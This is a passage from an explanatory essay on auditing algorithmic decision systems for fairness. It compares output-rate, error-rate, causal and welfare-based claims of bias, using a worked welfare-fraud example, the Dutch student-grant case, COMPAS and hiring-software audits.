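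Another answer is to change what a high score leads to, since mistakenly offering someone help does much less harm than mistakenly jailing them overnight. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that if the state can't measure a risk without racial distortion, that risk can't justify coercion. Where the state can measure risk reliably, Mayson says it should offer support instead of restrictions whenever possible.

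### When equal rates harm the same people

Equalizing output rates can leave members of the disadvantaged group worse off. The invented welfare office made 216 flags in total. If it instead chose 216 claims at random, it would investigate 27% of each group:

| | Model | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A investigated | 36% | 27% |
| Share of group B investigated | 18% | 27% |
| Honest claimants investigated in group A | 27 | 73 |
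| Honest claimants investigated in group B | 36 | 97 |
| Frauds found | 153 | 46 |

Fewer people in group A face an investigation, but nearly three times as many honest ones do.

The office could also keep the model but equalize the rates by setting a different threshold for each group, so that it flags 108 claims in each. This would spare up to 27 honest claimants in group A. But the original model missed only four frauds in group B, so at least 32 of the 36 extra flags there would fall on honest people. Someone might defend shifting the burden to them if group A is already far more burdened.

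Equal rates can do more damage when the output is a benefit. In the hospital study, equal selection rates would have cut the Black share of patients put forward for extra care from nearly 18% to about 12%, even though the researchers thought that share should have been far higher.

These examples are good arguments against making equal rates a target for every system, but not against measuring the rates. Fleisher warns against changing the evidence of a problem without changing its cause. For instance, a developer could equalize false positive rates by giving white defendants higher risk scores, which would leave Black defendants no better off.

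### Four claims an audit might support

People often call a system "biased" when they mean quite different things, and each meaning needs different evidence:

| Claim | Needs labels? | Needs a causal design? | Moral premise needed to call it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal burden: one group faces more investigations | No | No | This group shouldn't bear more of the burden, at least without a good reason |
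| Unequal error: the system is wrong about one group more often | Yes, or assumptions in their place | No | This kind of error matters, and differences in risk don't excuse the gap |
| Different treatment because of group: the same case would get another output if the group were different | No | Yes | The group shouldn't affect this decision |
| Overall harm: the system leaves people worse off than an alternative would | Usually | Yes | One person's loss outweighs another's gain |

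The official figures on the Dutch student grants establish the first claim but not the second. The third depends on what "because of group" means. Changing only a student's stated ethnicity would not have changed the formula's result, since the formula didn't use ethnicity. But Hedden counts treatment as based on group membership if membership explains some other trait that the system uses. By that definition, the formula may have treated students differently because of their background if their background helped explain where they lived or what they studied. Testing this would require studying how background affects those traits.

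The fourth claim involves comparing the system with an alternative, such as random checks or no checks, and following what happens to people. Fairness research mostly hasn't done this. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. By such a definition, a lender that refuses poor applicants because they are unprofitable isn't biased, even if its refusals widen racial inequality. Kasy wants researchers to measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups.

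The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related complaint in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have been using it to help jail people for crimes they might commit. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, they concluded that no existing tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Comparing error rates between groups couldn't reveal this kind of harm, which can fall on every group.

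When adding up a policy's harms and benefits, the legal scholar Aziz Huq would count both the costs to Black defendants and the benefits of crime control to Black people who might otherwise become victims. Hellman replies that a benefit to other members of a group doesn't make up for unfairness to the people the system scored. Huq's approach suits a decision about whether to have the policy at all, but it doesn't answer a mistakenly detained defendant's complaint that the system treated defendants unfairly.

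### Should organizations publish audits without labels?

One argument for publishing output rates is that they can reveal a problem early and cheaply. The Dutch student-grant agency used its formula for more than a decade before journalists raised the alarm. Comparing selection rates each year, with help from the national statistics office, could have prompted the same questions much earlier, without extra home visits. It would also have given the agency a reason to pay for better evidence. Hellman makes this argument about error rates, but it applies at least as well to output rates, because labels are expensive and an agency must decide where to look first.

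How strongly a disparity suggests that a system is unfair depends on what else the regulator knows. Suppose the regulator thinks one system in five is unfair, and that 90% of unfair systems produce a large output disparity. If 60% of fair systems also produce one, because base rates often differ, then finding a disparity raises the chance that a system is unfair only from 20% to 27%. If the regulator has good reason to think the base rates are equal, so that only 10% of fair systems would produce such a disparity, the chance rises to 69%.

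In the first case, most of the alarms are false. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the four-fifths rule a crude test that often flags practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do. A false alarm takes up staff time and may push a developer to equalize outputs that had nothing wrong with them.

False reassurance may be worse, because nobody investigates a system that seems fair. Fleisher describes a college that admits equal shares of white and Black applicants but chooses accurately among the white applicants and at random among the Black applicants. Narayanan thinks something similar has happened in hiring. Companies advertise that their software has passed a bias audit but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance. One video interview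 tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Software that scored everyone at random would usually do very well in an audit of selection rates if enough people applied.

These objections are strongest against using output rates to certify that a system is fair. They are weaker when an agency publishes the rates to show who bears a burden and says plainly that it hasn't measured errors. Withholding the rates can also give false reassurance, because people may assume there is no disparity.

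Labels cannot settle some disputes about unequal outputs, because the disputes are not about accuracy. Narayanan's example is Amazon's free same-day delivery. In 2016 journalists found that the share of people whose neighbourhood had the service was more than double among white residents what it was among Black residents. Amazon said that it chose areas based on cost and efficiency. Even if its cost estimates were perfect, people could still disagree about whether a company should help to undo the effects of segregation, and at what expense. Narayanan argues that the public should settle such questions through democratic politics, rather than scholars through their choice of fairness measure. To debate this case, people need to know which neighbourhoods get the service and who lives there.
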